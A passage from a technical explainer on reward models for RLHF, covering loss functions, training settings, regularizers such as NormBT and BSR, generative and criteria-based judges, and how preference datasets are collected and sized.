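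Developers can use ratings instead of comparisons. In this method, called regression, annotators rate each response and the head is trained to predict the rating. The usual loss is the squared error, so a prediction of 2.5 for a response rated 3 gives a loss of 0.25. Regression gives scores a fixed meaning. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, for example, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, and a regression model's predictions mostly stay in that range, so a fixed cutoff makes sense. However, regression depends on annotators using the scale in the same way.

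Before 2024, researchers could not fairly compare regression on ratings with Bradley-Terry training on comparisons, because no public dataset had both kinds of label for the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had annotators rate two responses to a prompt, then say which was better and by how much. They trained every model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama backbone. The best regression model, which predicted only helpfulness, scored 93.0% on RewardBench. The best Bradley-Terry model trained directly from the backbone, which used the scaled loss, scored 92.7%. A regression model that predicted five attributes, including verbosity, scored 92.4%.

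The team concluded that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotations. They tried three learning rates for each loss, tested up to four saved versions from each run on RewardBench, and reported the best result. Because they used the test itself to choose among so many models, a gap as small as 0.3 points is no evidence that either method is better.

Combining the methods worked better than using either alone. Training first on the ratings and then on the comparisons with the scaled loss reached 93.7% accuracy, while the reverse order reached 92.2%. The comparisons seem to add information that the ratings lack. Annotators agreed on a preference in 45.5% of pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness rating. When the team replaced the real comparisons in the second stage with artificial ones, made by subtracting one rating from the other, accuracy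 was 92.9%, no better than after the first stage alone.

The combination also avoids the high initial loss of a newly attached head, because the model already predicts helpfulness when the comparison stage begins. Training on comparisons alone can still give nearly the same accuracy, and the Bradley-Terry runs used a third as much computation as the regression runs.

### Typical settings and the single epoch

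Training a reward model takes fewer updates than other stages of training. The main settings are the batch size (the number of pairs that contribute to one update), the learning rate (which sets the size of the updates), and the number of epochs (complete passes through the data).

| | Nemotron-Cascade | HelpSteer2-Preference | When Distance Distracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone size | 72B | 70B | 2B and 3B |
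| Batch size | 256 | 128 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | best value from a search |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW | gradient descent with momentum |
| Epochs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 82,000 pairs, the Nemotron-Cascade model received about 320 updates. The HelpSteer2-Preference models, with fewer than 7,000 pairs, received only about 53.

Lambert writes that reward models are most commonly trained for a single epoch. At NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues found that one epoch gave the best results for Nemotron-Cascade. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, further epochs drastically raised the loss on held-out pairs and lowered RewardBench accuracy, though the same study trained its regression models for two epochs.

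The form of the Bradley-Terry loss helps explain why a reward model can overfit in its second epoch. If 69% of annotators would prefer response A to response B, the best score difference is 0.8. But the dataset usually contains only one verdict per pair, and the loss on that verdict keeps falling as the difference grows, to 0.05 at 3 points and 0.007 at 5. During the first epoch every pair is new, so the model can lower its loss only by learning patterns that hold across pairs. During the second it can also memorize individual pairs and push their scores apart in whichever direction the label favors, including the 31% of cases where the annotator disagreed with the majority. With a regression target, overshooting a rating of 3 raises the loss.

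One proposed remedy is label smoothing, which trains the model to predict the annotator's choice with less than full confidence, such as 90%. At 90%, training stops widening the gap between the two scores once it reaches about 2.2 points. In tests by Xie and colleagues, label smoothing lowered average RewardBench accuracy by 2.3 percentage points with one backbone and 0.9 with the other. It weakens the correction for every pair, including difficult pairs that already receive little correction.

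### Weak corrections for similar responses

The gradient for the head is the prediction error times the difference between the hidden states, as in the worked example above. Xie and colleagues point out that the second factor distorts training. When the model gets two pairs equally wrong, the pair whose responses have more similar hidden states can receive a much smaller correction.

If the hidden states in the example pair were only a tenth as far apart, 0.16 rather than 1.6, the score difference would be 0.08 and the predicted preference would be 0.52, barely above chance. The prediction error would be larger than before, at 0.48, but the push on the head would be only 0.48 × 0.16 = 0.08, less than a sixth of the 0.5 that the original, easier pair received.

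Close pairs often differ only in a small detail that determines which response is better. One pair in the study consists of two programs for finding the largest prime factor of a number $n$. They are identical except that the correct one checks whether the candidate factor $j$ is prime, while the faulty one checks $n$. A careful annotator would be certain which is better, yet the hidden states at the last token are nearly the same. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances between hidden states and the weakest gradients.

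The relationship between the gradient and the distance between hidden states is exact for the head. For the backbone, Xie and colleagues derived only an upper limit, under an assumption about how smoothly the hidden states change with the parameters, so they also measured the full gradient. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, it grew steadily with the distance.

Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

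$$w = \frac{\mu}{\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert}$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, the double bars stand for the distance between them, and $\mu$ is a running average of that distance over recent batches. A pair at half the average distance counts double, and one at twice the average counts half. In the worked example, the two pushes on the head become proportional to 0.31 and 0.48, so the harder pair now gets the larger correction. The program treats $w$ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing the distance in order to change the weight.

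NormBT raised average RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points in all four combinations of two backbones and two datasets. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. In one combination, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.8% on ordinary chat and by about a point on safety. Repeating one comparison with five random seeds gave an average gain of 1.5 points, with an uncertainty of 0.6, so the effect is probably real. Best-of-n selection also picked better responses with NormBT, as judged by a larger reward model.

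NormBT needs the running average $\mu$ because distances between hidden states drift during training. Without it, accuracy dropped from 73.6% to 67.8%, below the 72.3% of the ordinary loss. NormBT also relies on close pairs being informative. Some are near-duplicates on which the annotator's choice was arbitrary, and NormBT would amplify that noise. Xie and colleagues used curated data from which they had removed pairs with equal ratings. They also trained small models using plain gradient descent with momentum, while the large reward models in the table above used AdamW. AdamW rescales updates using the combined gradient of a batch, so it shouldn't remove the imbalance between pairs, but how much NormBT would help with AdamW is unknown.

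The imbalance may affect shortcuts as well as reasoning. Two responses that differ greatly in length or layout are likely to have distant hidden states, and their label then strongly influences the head, whatever the annotator's reason for the choice. Xie and colleagues raise the possibility that the loss overemphasizes superficial differences, though they did not measure length.

### Hidden states that spread out

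Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace a different problem to the same loss. A score is the product of the size of the head's weight vector, the size of the hidden state, and the cosine of the angle between them. They found that the weight vector's size stays near its starting value of 1 throughout training. The backbone therefore has to produce the ever larger score gaps that the loss rewards, and it does so partly by moving the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses further apart. As training went on, these distances grew on average and became more uneven, with a long tail of very large ones.

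They hypothesize that this spread causes overoptimization, by which they mean the reward model's own failure to generalize, where accuracy keeps rising on familiar data but stalls or falls on new data. To test this, they treated the preferences of a strong existing reward model as correct and trained other reward models to imitate it. One ordinary reward model trained this way had a rank correlation of 0.705 with the correct preferences on new prompts answered by familiar language models. The correlation fell to 0.587 when unfamiliar language models wrote the answers. This weakness matters in practice because a policy in training also drifts away from the responses its reward model has seen.

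The correction is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR). It adds the square of the average score in a batch, times a small constant $\lambda$, to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \left( \frac{1}{2B} \sum r \right)^{2}$$

The sum runs over all $2B$ responses in a batch of $B$ pairs. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so the penalty can fix the average score at zero without increasing that loss.

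Hong and colleagues say the penalty helps because it pushes back on each response in proportion to its own score, which restrains outliers. That does not follow from their formula. Scores of 30, −30, 1 and −1 average zero and incur no penalty, and when the average is not zero, every response in the batch receives the same push. Penalizing the average of the squared scores, which is about 450 for these four, would have the effect they describe. They did measure hidden states of more even size with BSR, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. But why it works is an open question, and the penalty may help mainly by keeping the scores from all drifting in the same direction.

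Other ways of restraining the scores were less successful. Dividing each score difference by the size of the two scores did worse than the ordinary loss in every test. A loss that stops widening the gap between scores once it reaches a set limit sometimes did better than the ordinary loss on responses from unfamiliar models. Adding separate terms that raise chosen scores and lower rejected ones should increase the spread, and it reduced accuracy, as expected under the hypothesis.

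The team used RM-Bench to test several strengths of the penalty with an 8-billion-parameter backbone. A pair in RM-Bench is hard if the worse response has the more elaborate style, and easy if the better response does.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Hard pairs (%) | Normal pairs (%) | Easy pairs (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
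| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

A stronger penalty hardly changes overall accuracy, because it raises accuracy on the hard pairs and lowers it almost as much on the easy ones. This is the pattern to expect from a reward model that relies less on style. The stronger penalty can still be worthwhile, because a policy in training will learn to exploit any preference for style that the reward model has.

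Hong and colleagues then used the ordinary reward model and the one with $\lambda = 0.001$ to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy. They report that BSR cut the length of the policy's responses by 40% and raised its win rate by 7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison that corrects for length. The 40% is relative to the policy before reinforcement learning, when the average length was 2,247. It fell to 1,337 with the BSR reward model and 2,180 with the ordinary one. The win rate rose from 2.6% before training to 8.4% with the ordinary reward model and 9.0% with BSR, so the 7% is a relative gain over the ordinary reward model. The absolute gain is 0.6 percentage points, which chance alone could easily produce on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

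The reduction in length is much too large to dismiss in the same way, and it came without an explicit length penalty. But Hong and colleagues trained the BSR model themselves and compared it with an ordinary reward model that its developers had already released, so the two may differ in more than the added term. A developer who wants to try BSR should train one reward model with it and one without, using the same data and settings, and compare the lengths of the responses each favors before using either to train a policy.

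## Alternatives to the single score

A single score takes little compute and makes responses easy to rank, but it doesn't show why a response scored well or where it went wrong. It also comes from one pass through the backbone, so the model can't work through a hard problem before judging the answer. Some alternatives output several numbers, and others write their judgment as text.

### Several attributes and a set of weights

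*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Each output predicts a rating using the regression method from the previous section. A second, small network called the gating layer takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the predicted ratings.

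The weights matter because different prompts call for different qualities. Suppose there are only two attributes, and response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while response B scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which might suit an algebra question, A wins by 0.83 to 0.27. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which might suit a question about poisons, B wins by 0.76 to 0.34.

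ArmoRM takes little compute to train and run. The team froze the backbone of an already trained Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters, then fitted the attribute outputs on a CPU and the gating layer on a single GPU. The labels are the expensive part, and they came from eight datasets of ratings and ten of preference pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.6% for the original Bradley-Terry model to 89.0%, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of the extra labels.

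Better data has since improved accuracy more than separate attributes did. In tests in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ArmoRM averaged 73.1% over three benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2, a single-score model of the same size with a newer backbone and far more preference data, averaged 83.2%. The main reason to choose attribute heads today is to see and adjust what the score rewards.

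That visibility helps with shortcuts, since a developer can check how much of a score comes from each attribute. But separate attributes are not automatically free of length preference. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of their attributes rose with verbosity, so they corrected each one:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score for attribute $i$, and they chose $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with the verbosity score on a reference dataset. The correlation may return on other data, including responses from a policy in training. A related method addresses the same problem during reward model training by using one head for length and another for quality.

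### Scores at every token or step

In mathematics and code, a developer may want to know whether a solution is correct, or which step is wrong. An outcome reward model outputs, at every token, the probability that the response is correct. It needs one label per response, $z = 1$ for correct or $z = 0$ for incorrect, and no pairs. Training copies that label to all $T$ tokens of the response and minimizes

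$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[z \log p_t + (1-z)\log(1-p_t)\right]$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability at token $t$. A process reward model instead gives a score at the end of each reasoning step, and it needs a label for every step, usually 1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect.

If a four-step solution goes wrong in the third step and reaches a wrong answer, the outcome label is 0 for every token, including those in the first two steps, which were correct. The process labels are 1 for each of the first two steps and −1 for the third. If two mistakes cancel out and the answer is right, the outcome label is 1 for every token. Lambert notes that outcome training therefore doesn't capture errors in the reasoning. He also warns that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers is still an ordinary reward model, not an outcome reward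 model, because it learns from comparisons and outputs one score.

Both designs score a response in a single pass. An outcome model is most useful when the correct answer is unknown at scoring time, for example when choosing among several solutions to a new problem. If the answer is known, checking it directly takes less compute and is harder to exploit. Labels based on correctness keep annotators' preference for long answers out of the data, but a model can still learn surface features that correlate with correct solutions.

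### Making intermediate scores coherent

An ordinary reward model also produces a number at every token, but only the last one means anything, as the "leave me alone?" example showed. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained the earlier numbers to predict the last one. The method, from Meta, needs only preference pairs and adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response:

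$$0.1\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(r_{k-1} - r_k\right)^2 \;+\; 0.01\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(r_k - r_K\right)^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the output at token $k$, and $K$ is the last token. The first term pulls each output toward the next one, and the second pulls it toward the final score. The program treats the later output as a fixed target in both terms, so the final score doesn't drift toward the early outputs, which are based on only part of the response.

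The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average. If half the responses with a given opening end up scoring 2 and the other half 0, the best output after that opening is 1. In reinforcement learning, a function that gives this average, the expected reward from the current point onward, is called a value function. PPO normally trains a separate value model to estimate it and uses the estimates to calculate whether a response turned out better or worse than expected.

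With a 32-billion-parameter backbone, accuracy at picking the preferred response from the first half of each text rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. With a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone, half-text accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. The larger model may have done well partly because the preferred answers in this dataset have a recognizable style from the start.

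Using one frozen model for both the reward and the value estimates in PPO cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, with similar reward scores. Nikulkov tested response quality with a different version, which trained a LoRA adapter for the value estimates. An automatic judge preferred that version's policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 34.3%, so sharing the model seems to have little effect on response quality.

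Coherent scores are a weaker substitute for step labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in mathematical reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter version of the method trained on final-answer labels scored 44.9. A 72-billion-parameter process model trained on step labels scored 78.3, although some of that gap must come from size. The method also doesn't remove shortcuts, because its target is the reward model's own final score. If that score favors longer answers, the predictions will too, but a developer could at least see the score rise during a needless closing summary.

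### Judges that write a verdict

The simplest generative reward model is a prompted judge, an existing language model told to compare two responses. It needs no training labels. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie, and tells the judge to ignore the responses' length and order. Telling a judge to ignore such features doesn't reliably work. *RightDiff* (2026) describes prompted judges as prone to stylistic shortcuts because they apply no structured evaluation protocol.

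A developer can also train the judge on preference pairs. The quickest version answers with a single token, and training raises the probability of the annotator's choice. A reasoning judge first writes an analysis, and reinforcement learning rewards it when its verdict matches the label. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of stories. It agreed with the labels 60.0% of the time before training, 64.7% after it learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning.

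A written critique gives a developer something to inspect, but it may not contain a good reason for the verdict. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can often be right by luck, and training then rewards its critique even if the reasoning is bad. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter open judge. In one example, a judge called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and chose the better organized one. The annotator had chosen the same answer because the other contained errors.

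A language model made these comparisons, and its best method agreed with hand labels on 46 of 49 test critiques, so the percentages are approximate. Rewarding judges for matching the human critique's main points, as well as for the right verdict, improved their accuracy, but it requires annotators to write out their reasons for at least part of the data.

### Scoring against written criteria

A judge can also check one response against a stated criterion, such as "clarity" or "avoidance of repetition". In the NVIDIA study *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extracted about 33,000 yes-or-no labels for such criteria from written human feedback. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to answer "Yes" or "No" with one token, and used the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" as the score. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. The table compares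 both with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs where one response is objectively correct, and PrincipleBench tests qualities such as clarity and relevance as well as accuracy.

| Reward model | Time per task | RM-Bench, all pairs (%) | RM-Bench, hard pairs (%) | JudgeBench (%) | PrincipleBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | under 0.1 s | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
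| Criteria, one token | under 0.1 s | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Criteria, with reasoning | over 10 s | 86.2 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

On the hard pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, stating a criterion raised accuracy by 16 points, and adding reasoning raised it by only 3 more. The researchers had picked a suitable criterion for each part of the test, but using "accuracy of information" throughout still gave 79.6% on the hard pairs. Using that single criterion on JudgeBench lowered accuracy to 70.9%, so the choice of criterion mattered more there.

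The reasoning model did worse than the one-token model on PrincipleBench, including on qualities that padding harms. It picked the less repetitive response in 82% of pairs, compared with 100% for the one-token model, and the more relevant response in 80%, compared with 95%. The team hypothesizes that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness and too little to other qualities.

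Scoring responses separately also keeps a judge from favoring a response because of its position. On JudgeBench, one judge that compares responses side by side was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second. Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts exposes the problem but doubles the computation. *CE-RM* (2026) also scores responses one at a time, using the same criteria for every response to a prompt. Its 4-billion-parameter judge did especially well on tests that resemble best-of-n selection.

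### Accuracy and computing time

Lambert's remark that generative judges tend to trail on reward-model tests no longer holds as a general rule. These are some of the results that Wu and colleagues collected:

| Reward model | Type | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | single score | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | single score | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
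| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 86.7 | 72.5 | 59.8 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B, fast mode | one-token judge | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B, slow mode | reasoning judge | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

The remark still holds for RewardBench, where single-score models lead, and for PrincipleBench. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) likewise found that generative models were behind on long answers, though ahead on the reasoning subset. But reasoning judges lead on RM-Bench, and NVIDIA's criteria model with reasoning has the best JudgeBench result in either table. The GPT-4o version in the table dates from 2024, so its scores probably understate what a prompted judge can do now.

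The Skywork and Fast-Slow models share a Qwen3 backbone. Fast-Slow reached a similar average with 20,000 training pairs, while Skywork used about 20 million, so reasoning may partly make up for a lack of preference data. But on the 8-billion-parameter model, a reasoned verdict took 27 seconds, about 230 times as long as a one-token verdict, which took 0.12 seconds.

Wu and colleagues cut the average time by 27%, with no loss of accuracy, by having the model reason only when its one-token verdict was uncertain. On RewardBench, reasoning corrected 671 mistakes but introduced 402 new ones.

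### Turning verdicts into rewards

A judge that compares two responses doesn't directly produce the separate scores that many reinforcement learning methods need. One solution is to score each response by the probability that the judge prefers it to a reference answer. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a single-score model and a generative one from the same 3-billion-parameter backbone on the same data. The generative model ranked responses better, but most of its advantage disappeared when its probabilities were used as rewards. After writing an analysis, a judge often gives one verdict a probability near 1, so narrow and clear wins get nearly the same score.

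The policy's AlpacaEval 2.0 result rose from 35.8% to 41.3% when researchers scored each response by how many of the policy's other responses it beat. But comparing eight responses with one another takes 28 judgments. At 27 seconds each, these take over 12 minutes if run one after another, while a single-score model of similar size needs about a second. Comparing each response with two fixed reference answers would take 16 judgments.

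When a judge scores one response against a criterion, its probabilities can work as rewards. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used their reasoning model this way to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. The policy's score on the second version of Arena-Hard rose from 44.0% to 55.6%. Training the same policy with the Bradley-Terry model raised the score to only 47.5%.

More accurate judges do not always train better policies. In the story-writing experiments, reasoning judges agreed with the labels more often than one-token judges of the same size, but the one-token judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight comparisons. The evidence is limited because the model that rated the policies was also a one-token judge from the same family. A different judge preferred the policies trained with one-token judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons. Raychev and colleagues also found that 94% of the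 stories from one highly rated policy began with the same line, so a high rating didn't rule out that a policy had learned a formula.

For ordinary chat data and large training runs, a single score remains the practical starting point. The alternatives suit more specific needs:

| Design | Output | Labels needed | Cost of scoring | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | One number per response | Preference pairs | One pass | Fast ranking on general prompts |
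| Attribute heads | One number per attribute and a weighted total | Ratings for each attribute, plus pairs | One pass | Seeing or adjusting what earns reward |
| Outcome model | Probability of correctness at each token | Correct or incorrect, per response | One pass | Choosing solutions without an answer key |
| Process model | One score per reasoning step | A label for every step | One pass | Finding errors in long solutions |
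| Coherent token scores | Expected final score at each token | Preference pairs | One pass | PPO with limited memory |
| Prompted judge | Verdict, usually with an explanation | None | Generating text for each comparison | Starting without preference data |
| Reasoning judge | Analysis and verdict | Preference pairs, ideally with written critiques | Often over 10 seconds per comparison | Hard questions of correctness |
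| One-token criteria model | A yes-or-no score for a stated criterion | Yes-or-no labels for many criteria | One pass per criterion | Known criteria and a risk of style shortcuts |

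## Collecting the comparisons

A reward model can learn only from the differences in its preference pairs. To build a dataset, developers choose prompts, generate responses, pair them and record annotators' choices. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a similar process that also filters out noisy pairs before people label them. The process starts with prompts that the supervised model handles badly. This makes sense because an annotator has little basis for choosing between two good answers to an easy question.

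### Prompts and responses

The prompts should resemble those the policy will see in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that PPO produced much weaker policies when the reward model had been trained on a different mix of prompts than the policy, or when the two had started from different models.

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who tried early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most 200 from any one customer so that heavy users would not dominate. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the prompts for the reward model, open questions 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English, so the reward model was trained on little data about preferences in other languages.

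According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators each wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses. Meta preferred comparing two responses to ranking many, mainly because it yields more varied prompts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had annotators hold open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn the annotator picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

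The two responses in a pair need to differ enough for the choice between them to be informative. Meta sampled them from two variants of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, drew summaries from supervised models, trained policies, best-of-n selection and the people who wrote the original posts. The largest group in their final training set, 12,779 pairs, compared a human summary with one from an early supervised model. Another 11,346 pairs compared two summaries from that model. They write that they chose the sources without a systematic plan.

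Developers should also randomize which response appears first. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favored the response they read last. Random ordering would have ruled out the explanation that stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

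### Strength of preference, ties and splits

Projects record the strength of a preference on different scales. Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point confidence scale, and Meta used four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". HelpSteer2 has three levels of preference in each direction and an option for pairs in which neither response is valid. It has no tie option because NVIDIA wanted annotators to look harder at small differences.

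Ties appeared anyway when NVIDIA combined the judgments of several annotators. The team took the three most similar judgments for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. It dropped the 22% of pairs that came out at zero and the 10% in which even those three judgments were more than two points apart. This left 7,118 of about 10,000 annotated pairs.

Researchers disagree on whether to drop weak preferences. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison with the weakest available preference and gave the rest equal weight. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to include than to leave out. Both results can hold, because a hesitant annotator may still be right more often than not, while an average preference of zero means that the annotators contradicted one another.

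Near-ties do carry little information. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set, but on only 54.7% of the pairs at the lowest level. The safest approach is to record ties and weak preferences, then train with and without them. A tie can enter the Bradley-Terry loss as half a win for each side:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

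This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. If the two responses differ in length in many ties, the loss therefore discourages the model from basing its scores on length.

Developers should split the comparisons into training and test sets by prompt, so that all the pairs from one prompt go into the same set. Suppose an annotator ranks response A above B and B above C. If the pairs A–B and B–C are in the training set, the model can learn to score the text of A high and the text of C low. It will then get the pair A–C right in the test without having learned anything about quality. In conversation data, the prompt for each turn includes the earlier turns, so whole conversations should stay in the same set.

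Ouyang and colleagues split their training and test data by customer, since one person may send many versions of the same request. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch it collected, so it had test pairs from every stage of the policy's development.

### How much data developers have used

Some of the newest sets are much larger because they draw on existing data instead of commissioning each comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) pooled pairs from more than 40 public sources. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) made pairs from users' votes on each other's answers on a question-and-answer site. NVIDIA still pays annotators, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) extends its approach to more tasks and languages. UltraFeedback, a widely used public set from 2023, has ratings by GPT-4 instead of people.

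| Set | Year | Size | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | 64,832 pairs | Contractors comparing summaries of Reddit posts | Summarization |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 ranked responses each | Prompts from customers and annotators, rankings by contractors | Following instructions |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 2022 | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness pairs | Crowdworkers' conversations with models | A general assistant |
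| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 pairs | Annotators' own prompts and choices | Helpful and safe chat |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | About 64,000 prompts, with 4 responses each | Many models' responses, rated by GPT-4 | Public training data |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | 2024 | 7,118 pairs | Usually 3 to 5 annotators per pair | Public training data, comparison of losses |
| HelpSteer3 preferences | 2025 | Over 40,000 pairs | Human annotators | Varied tasks and languages |
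| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated | Public datasets, checked by people and models | General reward models |
| WorldPM | 2025 | About 15 million pairs | Votes on StackExchange | Preparing a backbone for later preference training |

These sizes are in different units. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would give about 200,000 pairs with four responses per prompt and about 1.2 million with nine. Sources can also report different pair counts for the same dataset. *Llama 2* lists OpenAI's summary set at 176,625 comparisons, probably because it includes the ones OpenAI collected for evaluation.

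### What more data adds

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size added about 1.8. The three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore added roughly 3.3 points. If the trend continued, another 3.3 points would require about 512,000 comparisons.

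Bai and colleagues found roughly the same pattern, with accuracy rising by a similar amount for each doubling. Meta's reward models were still improving after more than a million comparisons. But all three teams measured accuracy on new pairs from the same collection effort, where learning any of those annotators' habits raises a reward model's accuracy.

The gains are less dependable on other tests. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) examined four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. Adding more of the same data often left accuracy on RewardBench unchanged and sometimes lowered it, for both small and large reward models.

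In the WorldPM experiments, the team sampled two answers with different vote totals for each forum question and treated the one with more net votes as chosen. It first compared three sites by training a separate copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The copy trained on StackExchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so the quality of the site mattered more than the range of topics.

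The team then trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million StackExchange pairs. The benefit depended on what the test measured:

- **Planted flaws.** On tests with polished but wrong or irrelevant answers, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- **Questions with a definite answer.** More data helped mainly the larger models.
- **Subjective preference.** More data brought no clear improvement at any size.

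According to the researchers, more training made the models less sensitive to style, while some of the subjective tests reward longer or richer answers. If so, part of the apparent plateau on those tests comes from the tests themselves. Votes on technical answers may also contain little information about what people want from an assistant, and another ten million votes might not supply it.

Forum data may still help prepare a model for training on a smaller set. Wang, Lin and colleagues report that it helped most when the later dataset was small, with gains of more than 10% on some tests. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade experiments, however, the WorldPM backbone's early lead disappeared during training on 82,000 pairs. A developer can check whether a dataset is large enough by training on a quarter of it, then half, then all. If the last doubling barely improves results on an outside test, money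 is probably better spent on higher-quality or newer comparisons than on more of the same.

### Careful labels against large numbers

Wrong labels reduce the value of every pair. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong at random. The correct 70% push the model in the right direction and the rest push it back, so the net push is 0.4 times what clean labels would give. Random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so the noisy set needs about $1/0.4^2$, or six times, as many pairs to train the model equally reliably. Consistent errors are worse because they don't average out. If annotators regularly mistake length for quality, a larger dataset only trains the reward model to favor longer answers more consistently.

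HelpSteer2 shows that a small, carefully labeled dataset can train a strong reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model on ratings and then on only 6,766 of HelpSteer2's comparison pairs. Their best version scored 94.1% on RewardBench in October 2024, ahead of more than 140 other reward models. In earlier results they cite, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored above 80% on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs after training on the original HelpSteer2 ratings, but below 60% after training on Anthropic's much larger set. The Anthropic data is also older and contains responses from weaker models, so careful labeling is not the only difference.

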